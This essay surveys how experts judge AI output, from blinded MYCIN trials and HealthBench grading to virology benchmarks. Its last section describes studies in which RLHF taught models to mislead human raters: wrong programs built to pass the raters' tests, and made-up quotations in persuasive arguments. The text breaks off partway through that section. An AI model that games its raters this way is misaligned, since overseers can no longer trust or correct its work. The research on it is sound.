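In *The Problem of Evaluation*, MYCIN's developers describe two early tests of its advice on patients with bacteria in their blood. In the first, part of a 1974 dissertation, five Stanford specialists reviewed 15 cases. In the second, five judges from Stanford and five from elsewhere also reviewed 15 cases. Approval was about 75% in both tests.

The judges knew that the advice came from a computer, and the developers saw signs that the judges were stricter with it than they would have been with a human consultant. One judge in the second test doubted that the computer had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", because you would have to see the patient to know. A human consultant working from the same chart would not have seen the patient either.

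The developers had wanted approval in at least 90% of cases, so they were disappointed with 75%. But they did not know what a human specialist would have scored.

### Ten cases and ten prescribers

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) dealt with both problems. The study used ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain for which doctors often have to choose drugs before they know which microbe is responsible. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription.

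Eight specialists from other institutions wrote down their own prescription for each case. They then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format, and the judges did not know that a program had written any of them.

| Who prescribed | Ratings that were favourable | Cases (of 10) in which most judges approved |
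|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 |
| Resident (a doctor in training) | 45% | 3 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 |

A majority of judges approved MYCIN's advice in 70% of these cases, close to the figure of about 75% in the earlier tests, which used a different illness. So the study does not prove that the earlier judges were unfair. Its main contribution was a human score for comparison. The Stanford specialists averaged 44% on the same measure.

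Comparing MYCIN's scores with human scores would not have been enough without blinding. A judge who thought no computer could tell how sick a patient was might have rejected advice from MYCIN that they would accept from a colleague, and this under-attribution could have made MYCIN score lower than the people instead of higher. The ten prescribers produced an average of only about four different treatments per case, so a blinded judge who rejected MYCIN's choice would often have had to reject a person's identical choice too.

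A list of drugs gives judges fewer clues that a machine wrote it than a chatbot's prose does, but it also leaves out the reasoning. MYCIN could explain its recommendations when a doctor asked, but the judges saw only drugs and doses. Their approval is evidence that MYCIN prescribed well, but it doesn't show that its reasoning was sound.

### Specialists who disagreed four times in ten

All eight judges had published clinical reports on meningitis, but they often disagreed. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, compared them in pairs and found that two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. The judges approved just over half of the prescriptions, so they would have agreed about 50% of the time by chance, which puts Cohen's kappa below 0.2. On 53 of the 100 prescriptions, no more than five of the eight judges agreed.

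Letsinger looked for a simple cause of the disagreement and found none. The disagreement was not concentrated in a few cases or prescribers, and differences in leniency did not explain it. A few judges tended to side with one another, but these groups were too loose to explain much of it.

The study also checked whether the drugs would work against the microbe that doctors eventually identified. The drugs chosen by MYCIN and by the specialist with the lowest approval (42.5%) would have worked in all ten cases, while those chosen by the specialist with the highest (62.5%) would have failed in one, so expert approval did not always match effectiveness. This was only a partial reference standard, because a doctor can cover almost any microbe by prescribing every drug, which exposes the patient to more side effects. In six of the ten cases, the doctors who treated the patients had given two or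 three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

### HealthBench and its 48,562 criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, judges a chatbot's answer on many separate criteria, whereas the MYCIN judges gave one verdict on each prescription. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to create 5,000 medical conversations, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. They wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation, according to BiopharmaTrend's *OpenAI introduces open benchmark to assess AI performance in realistic healthcare scenarios*.

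Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader decides only whether the answer meets it, adds up the points, and divides the sum by the total of the positive points available. A result below zero counts as zero. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the example of a user whose patient has haemophilia, a disorder that prevents blood from clotting. The patient is bleeding into a joint, and their blood pressure is falling despite treatment. The criteria were:

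- The answer tells the user to call for emergency help in the first two sentences (+10).
- The answer fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10).
- The answer mentions giving fluids (+7).
- The answer recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose (+8).

One medical chatbot recommended fluids and an unspecified dose of clotting factor, but did not tell the user to call anyone. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, which counted as zero. An opening sentence about calling the intensive care team would have raised the score to 17/25, or 0.68. Many doctors would want an emergency weighted like this, but a grader who misjudged that one sentence would get the score badly wrong.

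GPT-4.1, a language model, grades the answers. To check its grading, OpenAI collected doctors' own verdicts on whether answers met 34 of the most widely agreed criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 doctors. Nearly all cases had just two graders, and the doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Doctors marked the criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. This gives a kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of roughly 0.36.

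OpenAI's own figure for agreement between doctors is lower, at 55% to 75%. It may come from a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. Doctors scored between 0.57 and 0.73 on that measure, depending on the type of conversation. Agreement can be lower still on other tasks. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) cites a test in which emergency doctors gave a final diagnosis exactly the same score 52.6% of the time.

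GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-31B, a small open model, matched individual doctors' verdicts slightly better than other doctors did (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect). But when doctors disagree this often, matching them as well as a colleague does is not a demanding standard. A model can also score higher than a person because its verdicts are more consistent, even if its judgment is no better.

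### Doctors try to improve the answers

OpenAI also tested whether doctors could write better answers than its models. Doctors who edited answers from September 2024 models improved them, but doctors who worked without a model's answer scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the doctors' answers. Scores kept rising after that, and in an OpenAI chart GPT-4o scores 32.0%, o3 59.8% and GPT-5 67.2%.

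As OpenAI acknowledged, doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions, so the result doesn't show that they understood less medicine than the models. A doctor who writes three sentences loses points for every useful thing they leave out, even if they would have said it when the patient asked. The result does show that by 2025 a doctor could not be expected to beat a leading model at this kind of writing, so developers could no longer treat an ordinary doctor's answer as the ideal.

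The successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 and covers clinicians' own work, such as consultations, documentation and research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians. About a third of the examples came from doctors who were looking for the models' weaknesses, which should have put the models at a disadvantage.

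Before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, doctors also tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate. These conversations were different from those in the benchmark and probably easier. The doctors were also judging by different criteria, since an answer can be safe and accurate but leave out half of what a rubric requires. Reporting only the doctors' ratings would therefore give a very different impression from reporting only the benchmark result.

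In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of doctors compared answers from AI models with answers written by other doctors, who again had unlimited time and the internet but no AI. Across 3,500 responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the doctors and older models. The panel also found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. This is better evidence than a score from GPT-4.1 because doctors read the answers themselves. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and some of the panel may have recognised the chatbot's style, since 72% of American doctors in a 2026 survey used AI in their practice.

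### Doctors follow wrong advice

The MYCIN judges, unlike doctors who use a chatbot at work, had time to consider each prescription and no reason to rely on it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors using a chatbot would notice bad advice.

Researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Three other doctors graded the diagnoses and reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

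Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those offered some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for doctors' top-ranked diagnoses. Only half of the second group's recommendations contained errors, so if the other three cases were unaffected, the flawed advice lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, and the rest could not have been misled by it.

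This looks like over-attribution in use, because doctors who recognised a wrong recommendation could have ignored it. But the comparison group had correct AI advice, and nobody worked without AI. Some of the gap may therefore come from correct advice helping one group rather than wrong advice harming the other. A third group with no advice would separate the two effects.

Long experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions, judging by a study that *Augmentation or erosion* describes. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least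 experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

A well-timed warning can help doctors use AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average assessment from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these warnings, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The warnings may have made doctors think harder, or the doctors may have deferred to three models instead of one. If they deferred, the method will fail whenever all the models make the same mistake.

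Doctors who know that advice comes from a machine can evidently still trust it too little or too much. The judges of the 1970s may have marked MYCIN down, and many of the doctors in Pakistan seem to have accepted ChatGPT's errors. Both groups knew the source, but neither study isolates the effect of that knowledge. To measure it, researchers would have to give raters identical advice and tell half of them, chosen at random, that a specialist had written it.

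### Why doctors disagree

Sometimes one rater has made a mistake. In the MYCIN study, judges gave different verdicts on identical treatments for the same patient 22 times, and rejected a treatment identical to their own 15 times. Together these make up 4.6% of the 800 ratings. Some of these may not have been mistakes, because the judges could see the doses and may have objected to them, although they were told to consider only the choice of drug. Other evidence suggests that doctors are often inconsistent on hard cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

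Doctors can also apply different but defensible standards. In one meningitis case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four judges had also chosen penicillin, and they approved the prescription. The other four rejected it, having chosen to add a second antibiotic, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory could identify the microbe. Adding chloramphenicol reduced the small risk of missing an unexpected microbe, but it exposed the patient to the side effects of a drug they probably didn't need. The reason for the split is known only because Yu and colleagues asked the judges to write their own prescriptions as well as mark other people's.

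A third cause of disagreement is vague criteria. In another example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give more information. One criterion is that the response "must answer the query, and recommend professional advice". The chatbot declined to give a diagnosis and told the user to see a professional. Ravichandran and colleagues counted the criterion as met, but a stricter grader could reasonably say that the chatbot had not answered the query. Doctors could disagree about this even if they shared the same medical view of the headache. *ExecRubrics* (2026) notes that vague criteria can also lead raters to rely on their overall impression instead.

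In HealthBench, doctors disagreed somewhat more often on criteria that called for a value judgement, but the wording of the criterion and the length of the answer together explained only 1.2% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Some doctors were harsher than others, but differences between doctors explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers hardly changed the rate of disagreement.

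Disagreement was most clearly linked to missing information. Doctors split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked important context or was ambiguously phrased. They split in only 13.4% of cases where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). This is probably because doctors recognise when a medical question is unsettled and agree that a good answer should include that uncertainty. When a conversation leaves out the patient's age or other illnesses, each doctor may imagine a different patient. Adding the missing facts is therefore a promising way to reduce disagreement, but most disagreement would remain, because this factor explained only 3.4% of the variation.

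Newer rubrics try to remove avoidable disagreements before anyone grades an answer. Fourteen Chinese clinicians worked on *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), in which each criterion describes one behaviour and no medical claim earns points twice. The criteria also distinguish findings "suggestive of" a disease from those "diagnostic of" it, and two independent reviewers settle disputes about the criteria. *GAPS* (2025) generates its criteria from published medical guidelines, arguing that no one had to justify why one point in HealthBench mattered more than another. These methods deal well with vagueness, but in a dispute like the one over penicillin, a reviewer or guideline can only favour one side, and the scores will then look more certain than the doctors were.

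### When averaging helps

Averaging verdicts reduces error when doctors' mistakes are independent. If three doctors each misjudge 20% of answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong on only about 10%. Averaging doesn't help in the penicillin case, where the average verdict is that the prescription was 50% acceptable, which none of the eight judges believed. Asking eighty judges would only give a more precise estimate of how the profession is divided.

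It is hard to tell the two situations apart. One test is whether a rater's differences from other raters are predictable, since random slips are not. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts in language technology and computing who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a few of one expert's scores and had it predict that expert's other scores. Exact matches rose from 9% to 46% for one expert and at least slightly for all nine, so the experts' differences were not purely random. But some of the improvement could come from the model learning that an expert tends to give threes, which is a habit rather than a professional standard worth preserving.

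Asking experts to explain their standards may not reveal how they judge. Lin and colleagues also tried editing the model directly, using a description of each expert's background. When they added the expert's own account of how they scored, predictions got worse for seven of the nine experts. The experts wrote these accounts after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, or the model may have been too weak to use what they wrote. Asking judges what they would do, as the MYCIN study did, is probably more reliable than asking them afterwards for their principles.

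HealthBench's data can't be used for the predictability test, because no doctor graded the same case twice. About 82% of the variation in its verdicts is specific to particular cases, and nobody knows how much of that comes from carelessness and how much from considered judgement. Giving some doctors the same cases again a few weeks later would help show whether averaging their verdicts is safe.

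A majority of raters can also share a mistake, as the experts who believed in Clever Hans did, and adding similar raters does not correct it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were upset or wanted advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made it more comforting, but it endorsed the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame more often as a friend and less often as a therapist. As a therapist, it also offered other interpretations more often.

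Two clinically trained raters marked where endorsement occurred. Raters without such training, judging by majority vote, caught only 60% of the instances that both trained raters had marked, and they rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. Two language models that graded the replies one behaviour at a time agreed substantially with the trained raters, so a grader checking for specific behaviours could detect the difference.

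Averaging across qualities can hide a difference as easily as averaging across people. The friend and the therapist changed the replies in opposite directions, but this barely affected the single score for helpfulness. The untrained raters were not necessarily wrong about helpfulness, because someone who is upset may want a friend to take their side. Taking their side could still do harm, but the study had no evidence from the people who wrote the posts.

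## Biologists are outscored in their own specialties

Virologists have scored lower than language models on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of problems from virology laboratories that Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. Each virologist answered only questions that matched their own expertise. Developers who hire a specialist to rate a model usually assume that the specialist knows more than the model, which is no longer a safe assumption in virology.

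A virologist could score lower than a model and have expected to, so scores alone don't show whether experts underestimate models. Researchers also need to know what the experts expected.

### Questions that a web search can't answer

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, wanted to know whether models could help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Researchers usually take such problems to colleagues because the answers are seldom in textbooks. For SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of nearly six years of research experience wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other virologists reviewed each question, and neither side knew who the other was. The team also dropped questions that non-experts could answer with a web search. This left 322 questions, of which 221 included an image.

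In the version used to compare people with models, each question had four to ten statements, and the test-taker had to pick out all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. They said which methods they knew best and received questions about those. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) adds that they had not written or reviewed any of the questions they answered.

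The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. The table, which combines figures from SecureBio and AI Frontiers, shows how many virologists each model beat on the virologists' own questions. Newer models have since replaced all six models in the table.

| Model | Virologists it outscored |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% |
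| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% |
| o1 | 89% |
| o3 | 94% |

The virologists' score of 22% understates how well they judged individual statements, because one misjudged statement made the whole answer wrong. If every question had five statements, somebody who judged each one correctly 74% of the time would get all five right on 22% of the questions, and somebody who was right 85% of the time would do so on 44%. So o3's score could be twice the virologists' even if it was only moderately better at judging each statement. Zhang and colleagues also gave some of the questions to people with no background in biology, who scored 5.1% with an ordinary web search, so the virologists' training clearly helped them.

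The answer key also favoured the models somewhat. A few virologists had agreed on each answer, and SecureBio found that individual virologists matched the key less often than expected. SecureBio thinks the models did well because their training text contains the views of a great many virologists. It also noticed a few questions on which the models' answers consistently differed from the key, but did not say which answers were right.

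### A forecast that was wrong by more than five years

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. One question was when a model would outscore the best of five teams of virologists on the virology test. The resulting study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent expected this after 2030. By April 2025, o3 had matched the top team.

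The mistake mattered because the same experts' estimates of epidemic risk depended on how capable models were. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team. Their answers imply that they would have given a risk five times as high if they had known how close models were.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* concludes that experts were underestimating current models. That is probably right, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had outscored the median virologist long before the survey. But the respondents could also have overestimated the virologists. Someone who understood the models well but thought a team of leading virologists would score 80% would still have expected models to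 need years to catch up. SecureBio itself had expected the virologists to score higher.

SecureBio also asked some of the virologists who took part whether a model as good as they were at such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains. Such a model already existed, but they all said they did not use language models in their work. Some may have had reasons such as their laboratory's rules.

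### Neuroscientists and the less surprising abstract

In an earlier test, BrainBench, neuroscientists and models predicted results instead of solving practical problems. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different result. For example, "decreases" might become "increases". Test-takers had to pick the real version, so guessing would be right half the time.

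The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, and the models averaged 81.4%. Counting only answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on that item raised the human score to only 66.2%. All the models are now old, and some were small even by the standards of the time.

The models might have done well because the real abstracts were in their training text. Luo and colleagues checked for signs of memorisation by looking for passages that were much more predictable to a model than to an ordinary file-compression program. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the abstracts did not. But the measure also failed to distinguish scientific articles known to be in some models' training text from articles known to be absent, so it can't rule out that an abstract appeared there once. Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early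 2023, which had had more time to circulate as preprints, than on later ones. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience, leaving out preprints and the test items, and it still beat the experts.

It is less clear whether the models' scores show understanding. The models never explained their choices; the researchers measured how predictable each version was to a model and counted the more predictable one as its answer. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they must have been using the background and methods too. But *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. A neuroscientist who thinks understanding requires grasping the mechanism behind a result could accept the 81.4% and still reasonably decline to credit the models with understanding.

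*SciPredict* (2026) applies the idea to physics, chemistry and biology, with 405 tasks based on experiments published after March 2025. Some questions require a number or a written prediction, so noticing that a sentence reads oddly should be less help in answering them.

### From the page to the bench

Many biologists would object that answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Developers who use the virology test agree. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks a new model among the best on the text-only questions, but says the test measures knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a project.

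Even on written tests, the models' lead depended on the form of the question. On ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures, AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% and experts 79%. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions to require written answers. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that 19 scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42% on this version, and that every model tested, including o3, scored lower.

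*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical performance directly by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading models, including o3. After eight weeks, 5 of the 76 people without models (6.6%) had completed the three main tasks, compared with 4 of the 77 with models (5.2%).

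So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work.

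The trial measured what beginners could do with a model's help. A beginner may not know what to ask or which answers to distrust, whereas a virologist might get much more from the same model. The result is therefore a good reason not to infer practical success from a test score, but it is only weak evidence that the models didn't know the answers.

Experts made the opposite mistake about this trial. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. Their median prediction for the group with models was 27%. The median among the 17 virologists was 40%, about eight times the true figure.

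The virologists' biggest error seems to have been overestimating beginners rather than models, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. They had also predicted that 30% of the beginners would succeed without models, so they expected models to raise the success rate by a third, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate for the three main tasks. The superforecasters came nearer to the actual success rates, predicting 8% without models and 16% with them, but they expected models to double the rate. These comparisons are crude because they divide one median by another, and there were only 17 virologists.

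### Why experts might credit models with too little

Apart from prejudice against answers labelled as a machine's, the cause with the best evidence is a faulty answer key, since models scored much higher after physicists repaired the condensed matter benchmark. Another possible cause is experience with older models. GPT-4o beat about half of the virologists, and o3, released less than a year later, beat nearly all of them, so an opinion that was fair when based on GPT-4o could have been badly wrong by the time of o3. But nobody has shown that this explains the forecasts, and superforecasters, who are skilled at keeping their predictions up to date, also expected a long wait. Lack of use doesn't always make people pessimistic either, since people without models in the laboratory trial became more convinced during it that models would have helped them.

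The people who did have models became less convinced, though they were making slightly better progress than the others. A few memorable blunders may have outweighed a lot of unremarkable help, and the models did often get technical details wrong in one of the tasks. But the users may also have been right that the models helped less than they had hoped. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people the same number of errors but making some of them more striking. The idea that vivid blunders led virologists to underrate models is a conjecture.

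Experts may also judge a model by skills it lacks. A virologist who equates expertise with manual skill and a trained eye will be unimpressed by a model that can't do lab work, and may wrongly conclude that its advice is poor too. This is also a conjecture, but BrainBench provides some support for one part of it. The questions that were hard for neuroscientists were mostly not the ones that were hard for models (a correlation of 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty). Models must therefore fail some questions that experts find easy. An expert who tests a model with easy questions and expects it to do worse on hard ones will underestimate it.

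### What a lower-scoring rater can add

Zhang and colleagues think even experts are losing the ability to evaluate models reliably. Suppose a virologist who would get 22% of the questions right accepts a model's answer only when it matches their own. If the model gets 44% right, the virologist will reject at least half of its right answers, even if the model is right every time the virologist is. Training a model on those judgments would teach it to give up correct answers.

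Most raters do better than this because recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. But a virologist who can't run the experiment may have to choose between their own opinion and a persuasive explanation. A panel would help, but o3 had already matched the best of five teams.

A rater who scores lower than the model can still help judge its answers. Suppose the model is right on 80% of two-choice questions, the rater is right on 65%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 0.80 × 0.65 = 52% of the questions and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.35 = 7%, so when they agree, they are right 52 times out of 59, or 88% of the time. When they disagree, the model is right 68% of the time. The rater's objection is therefore a good reason to check the model's answer, but not enough on its own to overrule it.

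People can score lower when they overrule a better model. Zhang and colleagues found that people without biology training scored 25.3% on a molecular biology test with help from models, while a model working alone scored 49.2%. Across the study, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

A rater's judgement should count for more when the rater is confident and the model is not. In BrainBench, both neuroscientists and models were right more often when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues argue that combining their judgements can therefore be more accurate than using either alone, provided that they make different mistakes. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* studied such combinations using 100 BrainBench items written by GPT-4, because the gap between people and models was smaller on these items and a rater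 who is much less accurate than the model may have nothing to add. Developers could apply the same idea by asking raters to answer and state their confidence before they see the model's answer.

A second model would often be a cheaper checker, but the same questions tended to be hard for all the BrainBench models, with an average correlation in difficulty of 0.75 between models. A neuroscientist may therefore catch mistakes that a second model would repeat, even if the neuroscientist scores 63% and the model scores 81%.

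## Programmers approve wrong code from models trained on human approval

When a company trains a model using ratings as a reward, a rater who approves a wrong answer can change what the model writes afterwards. The same mistake by a referee or a virologist in a study makes that study slightly less accurate.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps:

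1. People rate a model's answers, or choose the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. It takes over from the people, who are too slow and expensive to rate every answer that training requires.
3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

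Only the people in step 1 check whether an answer is correct. Suppose they test programs only on small numbers. They will then rate a program that fails on large numbers as highly as one that always works, and the reward model will learn to score the two alike. If faulty programs are easier to write, training will make them more common, although nobody intended that.

### Raters before and after training

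In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect in two small models, both now old. One answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote Python programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

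The raters did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training. The reference standard for the passages was the verdict of several readers with no time limit. For the programs, it was an average of 34 tests per problem.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from ChatbotArena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers, and the other from people's verdicts on arguments about these passages. The team had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming model, so they imitated human approval instead. They observed that their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the official set. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as the raters' verdicts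 correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than those verdicts correlated with actual correctness (0.49).

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on these passages | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
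| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, falling by 1.8 points with the reward from public comparisons, a figure that *The Policy Cliff* (2025) repeats. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the model failing different questions. In the second row, the raters chose between two answers and were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

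Nine of the ten programmers made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of human approval, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

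### Code that passes the rater's tests

Before training, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, they could pass all of a rater's three to five tests, even though the model had never seen those tests. In one case, the rater caught the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but missed the errors in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

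The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. Their loops and conditions were more tangled, and they had fewer helper functions, the small named parts that let a reader check one step at a time. Raters who could not follow the logic relied on their tests, which the programs passed. The programs also contained fewer of the errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

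On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. It supported one wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The untrained model also invented evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other within the same argument.

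A programmer who knew about this could test large and awkward inputs, which these raters avoided, and ask the model to rewrite the program in small named parts. A detector that examined the model's internal workings was less help. It had caught deliberately sabotaged programs from another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on these programs.

### A reply about missing passages

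The reading results are weaker than they appear. In a 2026 reply, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the study's code that the training had cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it rated about 86–88% as insufficient to answer the questions. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. Under these conditions, a model can't learn to answer correctly more often. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time, leaving only the argument to improve.

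They then repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned before answering, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as it had in the original set-up, and they concluded that the model was no longer gaining reward at the expense of the task. This doesn't rule out raters being misled more often, because a model can stay at chance while its arguments grow more persuasive, which would raise the false acceptance rate. Nobody showed the new model's answers to people, so it isn't known whether that rate rose.

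In the LessWrong version of their reply, Wen and colleagues say that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. Their paper mentioned neither feature and presented the set-up as ordinary practice. The reading results are therefore poor evidence about models that can read what they are asked about. They are more relevant to questions that a model can't answer and a rater can't check, where persuasion is the easiest way to earn approval.

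The programming result has held up better. The training setup truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They did not rerun that experiment, so the evidence still comes from ten students and one model.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating after RLHF. But on a test called Marketplace, the same training increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how people's preferences can train a model to agree with users uncritically.

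### Ten attempts to get past a rater

A low false acceptance rate offers less protection than it seems to when a model can try repeatedly. Suppose a rater passes 20% of wrong answers and a model offers ten wrong ones. If the verdicts are independent, the rater rejects all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107. The chance that at least one passes is

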